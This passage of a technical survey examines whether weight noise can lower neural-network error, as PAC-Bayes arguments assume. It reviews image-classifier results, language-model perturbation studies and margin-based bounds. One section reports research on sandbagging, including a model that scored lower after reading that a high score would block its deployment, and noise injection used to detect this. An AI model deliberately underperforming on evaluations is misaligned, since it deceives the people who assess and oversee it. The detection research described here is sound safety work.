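Because of the trade-off between the two terms, the best bound may lie at a σ_train above σ_test, which suggests training with more noise than one expects in use. In the experiments, the best σ_train was above σ_test at all four noise levels. The gain over setting σ_train equal to σ_test was a negligible 0.01 points at σ_test = 0.02, 0.44 at 0.03, 0.61 at 0.05 and 1.97 at 0.07. Setting σ_train below σ_test never did better than setting them equal.

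The direction agrees with the theorem, but the bound can't explain the best amount of noise. On the assumptions above, the complexity term is about 13.4 at σ = 0.05 and 12.0 at σ = 0.07. A loss between 0 and 1 can't offset that difference, so the bound would be lower at σ = 0.07 whatever the losses were. In practice, too much noise reduced accuracy. With σ_test = 0.02, accuracy was 77.65% after training at σ = 0.05 and 76.24% after training at σ = 0.08.

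### Noise on the training loss and on the test loss

Their results on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, show that robustness on the training data reveals little about robustness on new data. With noise of 0.02 on the weights, a network trained at σ = 0.02 had 99.85% training accuracy and 63.27% test accuracy. Under the same noise, a network trained at σ = 0.08 had much lower training accuracy, 82.11%, but slightly higher test accuracy, 64.17%.

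The relation between the two losses also matters for the guarantee. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that if a bound for the trained network starts from its noise-free training loss L_S(w), the extra cost of removing the noise is exactly

(rise in training loss under noise) − (rise in test loss under noise).

If noise raises the test loss by more than the training loss, it adds a negative term to the bound, so L_D(w) is at most L_S(w) plus the complexity term. This condition is stronger than the noise assumption whenever noise raises the training loss. Anyone who runs the held-out test can check it by also measuring the training loss under the same noise draws.

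Jacobson and colleagues found that noise almost always raised the test loss by more than the training loss. Whether it raises the test error rate by more than the training error rate depends on σ. On the Tiny-ImageNet network trained at σ = 0.02, increasing σ from 0.02 to 0.03 lowered test accuracy by 3.6 points and training accuracy by 1.1. Increasing it from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered test accuracy by 16 points and training accuracy by 26, partly because training accuracy started higher.

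Sensitivity to noise also changes during training. On CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, noise-free test accuracy kept rising until the end, while accuracy at σ = 0.05 peaked earlier and then declined. Late training made the noise assumption safer at that σ, but it probably also raised the noisy test error that a PAC-Bayes bound has to bound.

### Other networks

Jacobson and colleagues repeated the measurements on deeper and wider networks, from 9 to 50 layers, and accuracy was always much lower at σ = 0.07 than at σ = 0.02. The accuracy of a 50-layer network trained with noise fell from 79.81% to 64.87%. They list no noise-free accuracies for these networks, so the results support a steady rise in error as noise increases but do not test the noise assumption directly. Replacing the Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, also lowered accuracy in every setting for which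 they report a noise-free accuracy.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports tests of five pretrained classifiers on ImageNet, with Gaussian noise of the same σ added to every weight. For each classifier, it gives the smallest σ on a fixed grid that lowered accuracy by at least ten points on 5,000 images, using one random seed.

| Network | σ | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
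|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 81.20 | 31.68 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 0.002 | 76.96 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 81.48 | 41.20 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | 82.74 | 40.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.02 | 77.80 | 19.68 |

The ViT is a transformer, so the sensitivity is not limited to convolutional networks. This table can't show an exception to the noise assumption, because it includes only noise scales that had already seriously reduced accuracy. Networks can fail suddenly as the noise increases. RepVGG-A2, for example, lost less than ten points of accuracy at σ = 0.001 but classified only four of the 5,000 images correctly at σ = 0.002.

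Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured held-out loss instead of accuracy on small language models with 20 to 150 million weights. Gaussian noise raised the loss on held-out text from the pretraining data, but by less for models trained with SAM than for models trained ordinarily. This gap was widest for the models trained on the most text.

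### Looking for exceptions

The most relevant tests use the noise scale at which a bound is informative. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report such results for the noisy networks that they certified. Beside each noisy network's test error, they give the test error of the fixed network at the centre of the noise. (For CIFAR-10, the percentages are the share of the training data that they used to learn the prior.)

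| Data and network | Prior centre | Bound for noisy network | Test error, noisy network | Test error, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 0.316 | 0.0921 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, convolutional | random | 0.217 | 0.0513 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST, fully connected | learned | 0.028 | 0.0202 | 0.0186 |
| MNIST, convolutional | learned | 0.016 | 0.0104 | 0.0105 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | learned, 70% | 0.183 | 0.1568 | 0.1553 |
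| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned, 70% | 0.167 | 0.1475 | 0.1480 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned, 50% | 0.271 | 0.1618 | 0.1639 |

With a prior centred on random weights, the noise has to be large to keep the KL divergence down. It raised the test error by well over half, so the noise assumption holds there by a wide margin. With learned priors, the network made nearly the same number of errors with and without noise. In the 24 settings on CIFAR-10, noise raised the error in 16, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in seven. The largest fall was 0.21 percentage points, or 21 images out of 10,000.

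These falls are too small to count as exceptions. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues drew fresh weights for every test image, so if the two networks differed in correctness on 300 images, the standard error would be about 17 images. Five of the seven falls come from the 15-layer network, but its results share a test set and some share a prior, so they are not independent evidence. Even a real fall of this size would hardly matter, because adding a margin of 0.005, about three standard errors, to the bound of 0.167 would give 0.172 for the centre network.

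The same tables list a cross-entropy loss, clipped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and noise appears to lower it in eight of the 24 CIFAR-10 settings. But the figures for the centre networks can't all be right. One MNIST network is listed with a loss of 0.0003 and an error rate of 0.0105. After clipping and rescaling, each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2/ln 100,000, or about 0.06, so the average loss at that error rate must be at least 0.0006.

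The simulations of analog hardware by Jacobson and colleagues contain two more apparent exceptions. They modelled a type of flash memory that stores each weight with a small error that depends on the weight's size. With these errors, accuracy rose from 80.27% to 80.28% for one network trained with SAM and from 77.17% to 77.19% for one trained with noise, differences of one or two images. So none of these experiments is convincing evidence that noise improves an image classifier, although at small noise scales the effect is often too close to zero to tell its sign.

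### Is the test circular?

Anyone with enough held-out data to test the noise assumption can use the same data to bound the trained network's error directly. With 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts L_D(w) within 0.015 of the measured error at 99% confidence, without using noise, a prior or the noise assumption. Dziugaite and Roy reported bounds of about 3% from held-out data, compared with 16–22% from PAC-Bayes. For certifying a particular network, PAC-Bayes plus a held-out test of the assumption takes more work and gives a looser bound.

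PAC-Bayes has a clearer advantage when data are scarce, because holding out a test set leaves less to learn from. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used four datasets with about 3,750 to 11,200 examples and randomly removed up to 98% of the data. They compared PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks trained on all the remaining data with test-set bounds for ordinary networks trained on 90% of it and tested on the rest. The PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly tighter once at least three quarters of the data had been removed. On the two smallest datasets, the test-set bounds were 0.7 to 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 0.2 on one and 0.5 on the other.

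At that point, a test set contains fewer than ten examples. Even a network that got nine out of nine right would have an error bound of 0.31 at their confidence level. They note a conflicting result from Foong and colleagues, who found that PAC-Bayes bounds were at best about as tight as test-set bounds, though on synthetic data with one-dimensional inputs and a different way of training. Any advantage doesn't extend to the trained network, because the certificates are for noisy networks and testing the noise assumption would require the held-out data that the method is meant to save.

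A better reply is that the bound is supposed to explain generalization as well as certify it. Dziugaite and Roy looked for structure in SGD solutions that provably implies a small test error. We can measure a held-out error of 1.8% without knowing why the network does well. A PAC-Bayes bound attributes the result to a large region of weights that has low training error and is not too far from the prior. Extending this explanation to the trained network requires the noise assumption, and measuring R is a reasonable way to check it.

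Using held-out data this way is not circular, because R is the difference between two errors and gives little information about their level. Networks with test errors of 5% and 50% can both have R = 0.02. But the explanation is still incomplete, because it relies on a fact about test error that has been measured, not derived. Testing many networks might justify making the assumption for similar ones without held-out data. The bound would then depend on a generalization from past cases, which the theorem's 1−δ guarantee doesn't cover.

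A test at one σ doesn't show whether the assumption holds at another, even for the same network. In the earlier threshold example with normally distributed inputs, noise with σ = 0.5 lowers the test error, but noise with σ = 2 raises it from 0.341 to about 0.367. Passing the test at σ = 2 therefore wouldn't justify the assumption for a bound that uses σ = 0.5.

Networks trained by the same recipe can differ considerably in how much noise hurts them, so testing the assumption on one doesn't show whether it holds for another. For the ordinary ResNet-18 at σ = 0.07, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across the three training runs, larger than the 2.5 points across noise draws.

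## Does noise ever make a language model more accurate?

The tests on image classifiers showed no convincing case of noise lowering test error. The strongest apparent counterexamples come from language models. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to every weight of pretrained language models and found many noisy copies that solved mathematics problems better than the original. For the largest model, most copies did at least as well as the original. These results seem to violate the noise assumption, which for an error rate means that noise does not raise accuracy on average.

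Their models were instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5, an open family with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and the noise scale was σ = 0.001. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P( s(w+ε) ≥ s(w) + m ),

where s(w) is the accuracy of weights w on some task. So δ(0) is the share of noisy copies that at least match the original, and δ(0.05) is the share that beat it by five points or more. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, δ(0) rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest, with 500 copies of each. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The density also grew with model size at the higher margins they tried. Gan and Isola picture a small model as sitting on a local peak of accuracy and a large one as sitting in a valley, with higher ground all around.

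### From density to average

Solution density counts how many copies improve, whereas the noise assumption is about the average copy. The average change in accuracy is the total of the gains minus the total of the losses:

E[s(w+ε)] − s(w) = ∫₀^∞ δ(m) dm − ∫₀^∞ P( s(w+ε) ≤ s(w) − m ) dm.

The density at positive margins determines only the first integral. Gan and Isola report densities instead of averages. None of the 500 copies of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K, so noise lowered its average accuracy and the assumption held. For the largest model, 64% of copies matched or beat the original, which doesn't determine whether average accuracy rose or fell. If those copies gained one point each and the rest lost three, the average would fall by 0.44 points. If gains and losses were both one point, it would rise by 0.28.

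A density near one half would also appear if accuracy on a task changed roughly linearly with the weights over the range of the noise. Half of the draws would then raise accuracy and half would lower it, leaving the average unchanged. We should expect such a slope, because pretraining minimizes the loss on a huge mixture of text, and nothing makes it stop at the best weights for Countdown. Densities of 60% and 64%, which include ties, are not very far from one half.

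Two details of the experiment also make its results harder to interpret. First, the models picked their words at random in proportion to probability, so chance affects every score. If noise had no effect and the original happened to score 0.36 standard deviations below its expected score, 64% of the copies would match or beat it. This could distort a single density, but it would not explain a steady rise over a whole family of models. Second, the code reused the same random numbers for all weight matrices of the same shape. With shared noise, the small-σ effect on a loss depends on mixed second derivatives between layers as well as on the Hessian trace, so it can be negative even in networks where the trace cannot. Gan and Isola found that independent noise gives similar results (55.6% against 54.0% on Countdown), but they tested a vote among many copies, which doesn't show how noise affects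 the average copy.

### Why the good copies are specialists

To test whether the same copies do well on every task, Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Spectral discordance rose steadily with model size. They conclude that the pretrained weights are a compromise between many tasks, and that a perturbation that happens to improve the model on one task makes it worse on others.

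The slope picture gives much the same result more simply. Each task has its own uphill direction. In a space of billions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so how far a random draw moves along one is nearly independent of how far it moves along the other. The discordance is then about 1, which means that a copy that is good at one task is average at the others. If gains on one task systematically came with losses on others, the discordance would exceed 1, up to a maximum of 7/6 for seven tasks. Luck in the scoring also pushes the measure toward 1, since a copy that gets lucky on chemistry questions is no more likely to get lucky on arithmetic.

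### The best draw, the vote and the average

The main gains in *Neural Thickets* come from a procedure called RandOpt. It draws 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 example questions, keeps the best 50, and answers new questions by majority vote among them. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) follows the same protocol and also reports how the single best copy did on new questions.

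| Model | Countdown: original | Best copy | Vote of 50 | GSM8K: original | Best copy | Vote of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 86.7 |

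Nearly all of the improvement comes from the vote, which can be far more accurate than any of its members. If every copy is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer wins almost every vote. The noise assumption is about the average error of single copies, so the success of a vote is not evidence for or against it. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) reports the same pattern with noise scaled separately for each part of the network. On Countdown, the best of 3,000 copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 16.2%, compared with 12.4% for the original and 39.1% for a vote of 25 copies.

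Zhang and colleagues tested five models on five tasks. The best copy beat the original in 16 of the 25 combinations and did worse in nine. In 13 of the 25, the difference was one point or less. The average gain was 1.6 points, which probably overstates what noise does to an average copy, because the best copy was chosen by its score on the 200 examples. It would be better than a random draw if those scores carried any information about new questions.

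Scores on the 200 selection examples exaggerate the gains considerably. If every copy had exactly the original's true accuracy but disagreed with it on 16% of questions, the measured difference would still have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The best of 5,000 such copies would look about 10 points better than the original if their chance differences were independent. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, when they repeated the Countdown experiment on OLMo 3. Their best copy was 11 points ahead of the original on the selection questions and 2.4 points ahead on new ones.

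### Moving the noise to the output scores

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains of the vote and then tested whether they required weight noise. Adding noise to only one layer block of OLMo 3 still recovered much of the gain, whichever block they chose. They then left all the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's output scores instead. At each step, a language model scores every entry in its vocabulary and, in the simplest mode, outputs the entry with the highest score. Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per entry and added the same numbers to the scores at every step and for every question. Each set of random numbers replaces a noisy copy of the model, and the selection and the vote work as before.

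On 300 competition mathematics problems, this raised OLMo 3's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise with the same number of draws. In a matched comparison over 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three. Selection was sometimes unnecessary. On Countdown, taking the most common of 50 answers sampled from the unmodified OLMo 3 gave 92.1%, against 91.7% for weight noise and 66.6% for a single answer. But selection helped weaker models, whose answers are often too unreliable for a plain vote.

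The rival explanation is that noise produces varied answers and voting over them improves accuracy, which doesn't require better models near the original. Dufour and colleagues say that such models may still exist. Their language experiments also stop at 7 billion weights, well short of the sizes where Gan and Isola found the highest densities of better models.

They support this interpretation with a linear approximation. At σ = 0.001, the first-order effect of weight noise on the output scores correctly predicts 89.7% of the cases in which noise changes the model's top choice, but at σ = 0.004 it predicts only 47.2%.

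Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimizes, is convex in the output scores. If noise only shifted the scores by random amounts with mean zero, as in this approximation, Jensen's inequality would guarantee that it never lowers the average cross-entropy, on any text and for any model. Noise could still raise accuracy, because a small shift can turn a wrong top choice into a right one. The guarantee is only approximate for real weight noise, because the scores are nonlinear functions of the weights. But it is a reason to expect apparent violations of the noise assumption to show up in accuracy first. Watts and colleagues found that noise raised the loss on held-out pretraining text.

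### The size of the target

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a reason why noise can improve some models and not others. They trained a simple adapter that adds one vector, the same for every input, to the network's internal state after each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, it matched a standard fine-tuning method that trains about a hundred times as many parameters. They infer that the pretrained model already has most of the ability and only needs to be steered toward using it.

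For nine simple behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they measured how far they could rescale or rotate this push before it lost half of its effect. These limits give the size of a target region. A random perturbation should improve the model if it lands in this region, which is more likely if the region is large.

To check this, they drew 300 noisy copies of each model at several noise scales, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions, and retested those on 64 new ones. They called a copy an expert if it still answered fluently and beat the original by at least ten points on the retest. Among the 162 pairs of model and behaviour, the search found an expert for none of the quarter with the smallest regions and for 17% of the quarter with the largest. The three behaviours with the smallest regions had no experts in any model. This supports the idea, although a behaviour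 that is easy to trigger could have both a large region and many experts for some other reason.

The retest also indicates how rare substantial improvements are. On GSM8K, 20% of the selected copies passed on average, with 87% in two models and at most 3% in ten others. At a 20% pass rate, the search confirmed four copies out of 300. On the nine behaviours, the average pass rate was 1.3%. These figures describe the upper tail of the distribution, and a few copies can be excellent even if the average copy is worse than the original. The region also surrounds the adapted state, not the original weights, so its size indicates how often noise lands in it but not how much accuracy is lost when it misses.

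### Models that underperform on purpose

A clearer exception comes from research on sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes using weight noise to detect it. The paper's premise is that noise "should never substantially improve performance" if a model is showing its true ability. This premise is close to the noise assumption, but it is stronger because it applies to every draw of the noise and weaker because it tolerates small improvements.

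They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five noise draws, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. For ordinary models, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. For models instructed to answer wrongly, or trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, it was between 1.18 and 10.29.

The ratios for ordinary models are weak evidence about the average effect of noise. The sweep includes σ = 0, so the ratio should not fall below 1 even if noise always lowers accuracy. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 scores, so chance alone would put it a few per cent above 1.

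A ratio of 10.29, among the largest, means that the model scored at most 9.7% without noise, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The test was multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Noise that only scrambled the model's choices would therefore multiply its accuracy by at least 2.5 on average. The network trained on wrong labels violates the assumption in the same way. Noise can also do more than make a model guess. Mistral Large, a 120-billion-weight model, underperformed on 30 word problems after reading a note that a high score would prevent its deployment. It scored 66.6%, while two noisy copies scored 100% and no longer mentioned the note in their written reasoning.

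In the password experiment, the best noisy copy of one model was no more accurate than the original on GSM8K when the prompt included the password, but 5.0 times as accurate when it didn't. Only the prompt differed between the two cases, so the noise assumption can hold for a set of weights on one distribution of inputs and fail for the same weights on another.

A follow-up, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used random low-rank changes to the weights instead of full Gaussian noise and replicated the original results on models instructed to underperform. Its ratio is again the maximum over noise levels and random draws.

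Gan and Isola considered sandbagging as an explanation for their results and rejected it. Their method also improved a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through instruction training and whose training data and recipe are public. But the original model may have scored below its ability by accident. Of the gains from a 50-copy vote on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from problems that the original had solved but written in the wrong format for the automatic checker, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong. The vote lost 0.7 points on problems that the original had got right. When a model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format, almost any change in its behavior could raise its score.

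### Where the assumption may really fail

Among ordinary models, OLMo 3 on Countdown is the best candidate for violating the assumption that noise does not raise average accuracy. Dufour and colleagues give the average accuracy of unselected noisy copies, which is rarely reported. On 200 new questions it was 69.4%, against 67.7% for the original. Copies that had done best on the selection questions reached 69.7%, so random copies had nearly all of the same advantage over the original.

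A rise of 1.7 points is between three and four questions out of 200. If a copy and the original differed on 20 of the questions, the standard error for one draw would be 2.2 points, and more draws would not make up for the small number of questions, so the rise alone could be chance. A second result also suggests that noise can help. When Dufour and colleagues added noise to a single weight matrix in the first block of OLMo 3, between 92% and 98% of the copies beat the original on the 200 selection questions, depending on the matrix. If the scores were roughly normal with a spread of two points, the average copy was about three or four points ahead. But all of these copies were compared with the same single score for the original on the same questions, so this is still one comparison on a small test. A few thousand fresh questions would be needed to settle the matter, and it would not be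 surprising if the rise were real.

Violations are also likely wherever the original model does worse than guessing. In the reruns by Dufour and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model classified chemical reactions into ten types with an accuracy of 6.3%. Random guessing gives 10%, and always naming the most common type gives 31.9%. The vote of noisy copies reached exactly 31.9%, which suggests that the selected copies were just naming that type. On Countdown, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.1%, so noise can hardly lower its accuracy.

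In all of these candidates, the score measures something that the weights did not learn to do well, because the model never trained on the task in that form or because it followed an instruction to fail. The noise assumption in a PAC-Bayes argument is instead about new data from the training distribution. Gan and Isola illustrate the difference with a small network that learns to continue curves. After training on a mixture of straight lines, waves and other shapes, the network often continued a straight line badly, and some of 1,000 noisy copies did much better. After training on straight lines alone, it was almost perfect, and no copy improved on it.

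The difference also limits how much these results count against the theory. The weights of a pretrained model do not depend on a fresh set of Countdown questions, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the model's error on that task directly, without adding noise or assuming anything about its effect. The assumption matters once someone fine-tunes the model on Countdown examples and wants to compute a bound from those same examples. It then has to hold at the fine-tuned weights, and none of these studies measured the average effect of noise there.

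Such a bound would also be hard to make informative at σ = 0.001. If the prior is centred on the pretrained weights and has the same width as the noise, and fine-tuning moves the weight vector by a total distance of 1, the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²), or 500,000. With 10,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 5. For it to fall below 1, the weights would have to move by less than about 0.2, or the noise would have to be about five times larger than in the experiments on solution density.

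## Can margins replace the assumption?

Measurements can support the noise assumption for tested networks, but they don't prove it for others. The oldest way to do without the assumption uses margins. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier is right, and a larger margin means the scores must change more before the answer changes. If noise rarely moves the scores by more than a fraction of the margin, the noisy and trained networks usually agree on every example with a large margin, and a guarantee for the noisy network can carry over to the trained one.

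### Linear classifiers

Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), worked this out for classifiers that predict the sign of w·x. Suppose w has length 1, the inputs x have length at most 1, and the label y is +1 or −1, so that the margin is y(w·x). The prior P is a standard Gaussian. Q is P restricted to weight vectors whose component along w exceeds some value μ, so the two match in every direction perpendicular to w. The KL divergence is therefore ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ, and it does not depend on the number of weights.

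For a training example with a margin of at least γ, the part of the draw along w moves its score in the right direction by at least μγ, and the rest adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1. With μ = 3/γ, the noise exceeds this shift in only about one in a thousand draws. At γ = 0.25, μ is 12 and the KL divergence is about 75. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.25, about 200 examples are enough to bound the noisy classifier's test error below 0.5.

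Langford and Shawe-Taylor give two ways to get from the noisy classifier's error back to that of w. The simpler one pairs each draw with the equally likely draw obtained by reversing its component perpendicular to w. At least one of the two classifies any given input as w does. So wherever w is wrong, the noisy classifier is wrong at least half the time, and L_D(w) ≤ 2E_Q[L_D]. The noise assumption, weakened by a factor of two, is therefore a theorem for linear classifiers.

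The factor of two also doubles the training error, which hurts if w makes many mistakes on the training set. The other way requires larger margins on the training examples. With μ doubled to 6/γ, noise rarely changes a margin, measured relative to μ, by more than γ/2. If w is wrong on a new example, the noisy classifier therefore almost always has a margin below γ/2 there, and PAC-Bayes bounds how often that happens. The training error now enters only once, but the KL divergence is about four times as large, 292 instead of 75 in the example. McAllester later stated this bound explicitly in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* (2003) and showed that PAC-Bayes gives significantly tighter margin bounds than earlier methods.

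The pairing argument needs a score that is linear in the weights, so that opposite noise vectors change it by opposite amounts. A neural network's scores are generally not linear in its weights, so the majority vote of the noisy copies can differ from the trained network's answer. The argument with γ/2 still works if one can bound how much the noise changes the scores.

### A lemma for any network

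Let f_w(x) be the vector of scores that the weights w give to an input x. The margin loss L_S^γ(w) is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ, and L_D^γ(w) is the same share for new data. Both are error rates at γ = 0, and neither can decrease as γ grows.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove the following lemma. Fix γ and a prior P before seeing the data. With probability at least 1−δ over the training set, every w satisfies

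L_D(w) ≤ L_S^γ(w) + 4 sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n−1) ),

where Q is the distribution of w+ε, for any noise ε such that

Pr( every score changes by less than γ/4 on every input ) ≥ 1/2.

Both error terms now belong to the trained network, and the noise appears only in the KL divergence.

To prove the lemma, call a draw of the noise quiet if it changes every score by less than γ/4 on every input. Let Z be the probability of a quiet draw, which is at least 1/2, and let Q̃ be Q conditioned on the draw being quiet.

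A quiet draw w̃ lowers the score of the correct class by less than γ/4 and raises any rival's by less than γ/4, so it changes every margin by less than γ/2. If the trained network gets an example wrong, its margin there is at most 0, and the margin under w̃ is below γ/2. In the same way, if the margin under w̃ is at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network's margin there is below γ. So every quiet draw satisfies

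L_D(w) ≤ L_D^{γ/2}(w̃) and L_S^{γ/2}(w̃) ≤ L_S^γ(w).

Both inequalities still hold after averaging over Q̃. The margin loss lies between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it and connects the two:

L_D(w) ≤ E_Q̃[L_D^{γ/2}] ≤ E_Q̃[L_S^{γ/2}] + complexity term ≤ L_S^γ(w) + complexity term.

This complexity term contains KL(Q̃‖P), which is awkward to compute because Q̃ is a Gaussian with an irregular region cut out. Splitting the KL divergence of Q into quiet draws and the rest gives

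KL(Q‖P) = Z KL(Q̃‖P) + (1−Z) KL(Q̃ᶜ‖P) − H(Z),

where Q̃ᶜ is Q restricted to the draws that are not quiet, and H(Z) = −Z ln Z − (1−Z) ln(1−Z) is less than 1. KL divergences are never negative, so we can drop the middle term. Dividing by Z, which is at least 1/2, gives KL(Q̃‖P) ≤ 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1), and substituting this into the complexity term proves the lemma.

The factor of 4 in the lemma comes from a loose version of the PAC-Bayes theorem. With the version proved at the start, the complexity term becomes

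sqrt( (KL(Q‖P) + 1 + ½ ln(n/δ)) / (n−1) ),

which is about a quarter as large, and only about √2 times the complexity term for the noisy network with the same Q. The threshold of one half is also a convenience. If only a tenth of the draws were quiet, the KL divergence would grow tenfold instead of twofold. So derandomization itself is cheap here. The expensive part is finding a σ small enough to meet the condition.

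### How this differs from the noise assumption

The noise assumption restricts only an average over test data in one direction, whereas the γ/4 condition restricts individual scores in both directions on every possible input. The γ/4 condition doesn't involve labels or the distribution D, so one can hope to prove it from the weights alone.

Neither condition implies the other. Noise that ruins a network's accuracy satisfies the noise assumption but violates the γ/4 condition. Light noise that meets the γ/4 condition can still lower the test error slightly, which violates the noise assumption, by correcting a few examples just on the wrong side of the boundary. The lemma still holds in that case because it compares the trained network's error with the noisy network's margin loss at γ/2, which also counts correct predictions with margins below γ/2 as errors.

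The γ/4 condition also makes the training term easier to compute. That term is the margin loss of the trained network, so it takes one pass over the training set instead of many noise draws. A larger γ permits more noise but counts more training examples as errors. The best γ depends on the data, so in practice one fixes a list of values beforehand and accepts a slightly looser bound for choosing among them, as with the prior variances.

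One practical drawback is that the margin loss is a step function. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that gradient descent cannot minimize it directly, so training has to use a different loss from the one in the bound.

### What the layer norms allow

Applying the lemma requires a σ that satisfies its condition. Neyshabur and colleagues derive one for plain ReLU networks with d layers of at most h units each. Let W_i be the weight matrix of layer i, U_i the noise added to it, and B the largest length of an input vector. The spectral norm ‖W_i‖₂ is the largest factor by which W_i can stretch a vector.

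Changes in the output build up layer by layer. A change that arrives at layer i grows by a factor of at most ‖W_i‖₂ + ‖U_i‖₂, and the noise in that layer adds a further change of at most ‖U_i‖₂ times the length of the layer's input. The ReLU units never increase a difference between two values. If every ‖U_i‖₂ is at most ‖W_i‖₂/d, the growth factors exceed the noise-free ones by at most (1+1/d)^d in total, which is less than e, and the output changes by at most

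e B × (product of all ‖W_i‖₂) × (sum of all ‖U_i‖₂/‖W_i‖₂).

Gaussian noise of scale σ gives matrices whose spectral norms are all at most σ sqrt(2h ln(4dh)) with probability at least 1/2. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network does not change its predictions, so we can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β. Setting the output change to γ/4 then gives

σ = γ / ( 42 d B β^(d−1) sqrt(h ln(4dh)) ).

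Because β depends on the data, Neyshabur and colleagues fix a grid of values for it in advance, and the rounding accounts for part of the constant 42. With a prior of the same width σ centred at zero, the KL divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), and the complexity term is of the order of

sqrt( B² d² h ln(dh) × (product of ‖W_i‖₂²) × (sum of ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²) / (γ² n) ),

where ‖W_i‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights in layer i.

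To see how large this is, we arrange the million weights of the running example in four layers of 500 by 500, keeping ‖w‖ = 30 and n = 50,000. We take inputs of length at most 10 and γ = 10. The table uses the smaller constant from above.

| Spectral norm of each layer | Largest σ allowed | Complexity term, prior as wide as the noise | Complexity term, best prior width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000089 | 1,070 | 10.8 |
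| 2 | 0.000011 | 8,500 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 0.0000033 | 28,800 | 13.5 |

For the complexity term to drop below 1, σ would have to be about 0.09, roughly 8,000 times the value allowed at a spectral norm of 2. Each additional layer with norm 2 halves the allowed σ, ignoring smaller factors. In a network of 28 such layers, β^(d−1) is about 134 million.

The last column uses the best prior variance from the first section, for which the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ. This makes the divergence much smaller, but also roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the bound is no better than one based on counting parameters. Neyshabur and colleagues chose the equal widths because they wanted a bound that depends on norms instead.

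The first row is also vacuous, so the product of norms is not the only problem. Large norms also allow large margins, up to roughly B times the product of norms. If every training example in the second row had a margin of 160, the most optimistic case, the third column would still be about 530. The remaining 530 comes from the depth, the width and the size of the weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues were interested in a simple proof that ties generalization to norms and margins, and they do not present their bound as a numerical guarantee. They write that Dziugaite and Roy's bounds are much tighter, and that a revised bound by Bartlett and colleagues, proved by a different method, is strictly better. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still takes up the same perturbation condition and spectral-norm bound, in which a small gap requires small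 norms and large margins.

### Noise resilience that carries over to new data

The spectral norms appear because the condition must hold for every input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, replace that condition with one on a single input at a time. A network is noise-resilient at an input if, with probability at least 1−1/√n over the noise, its margin there changes by no more than a set amount.

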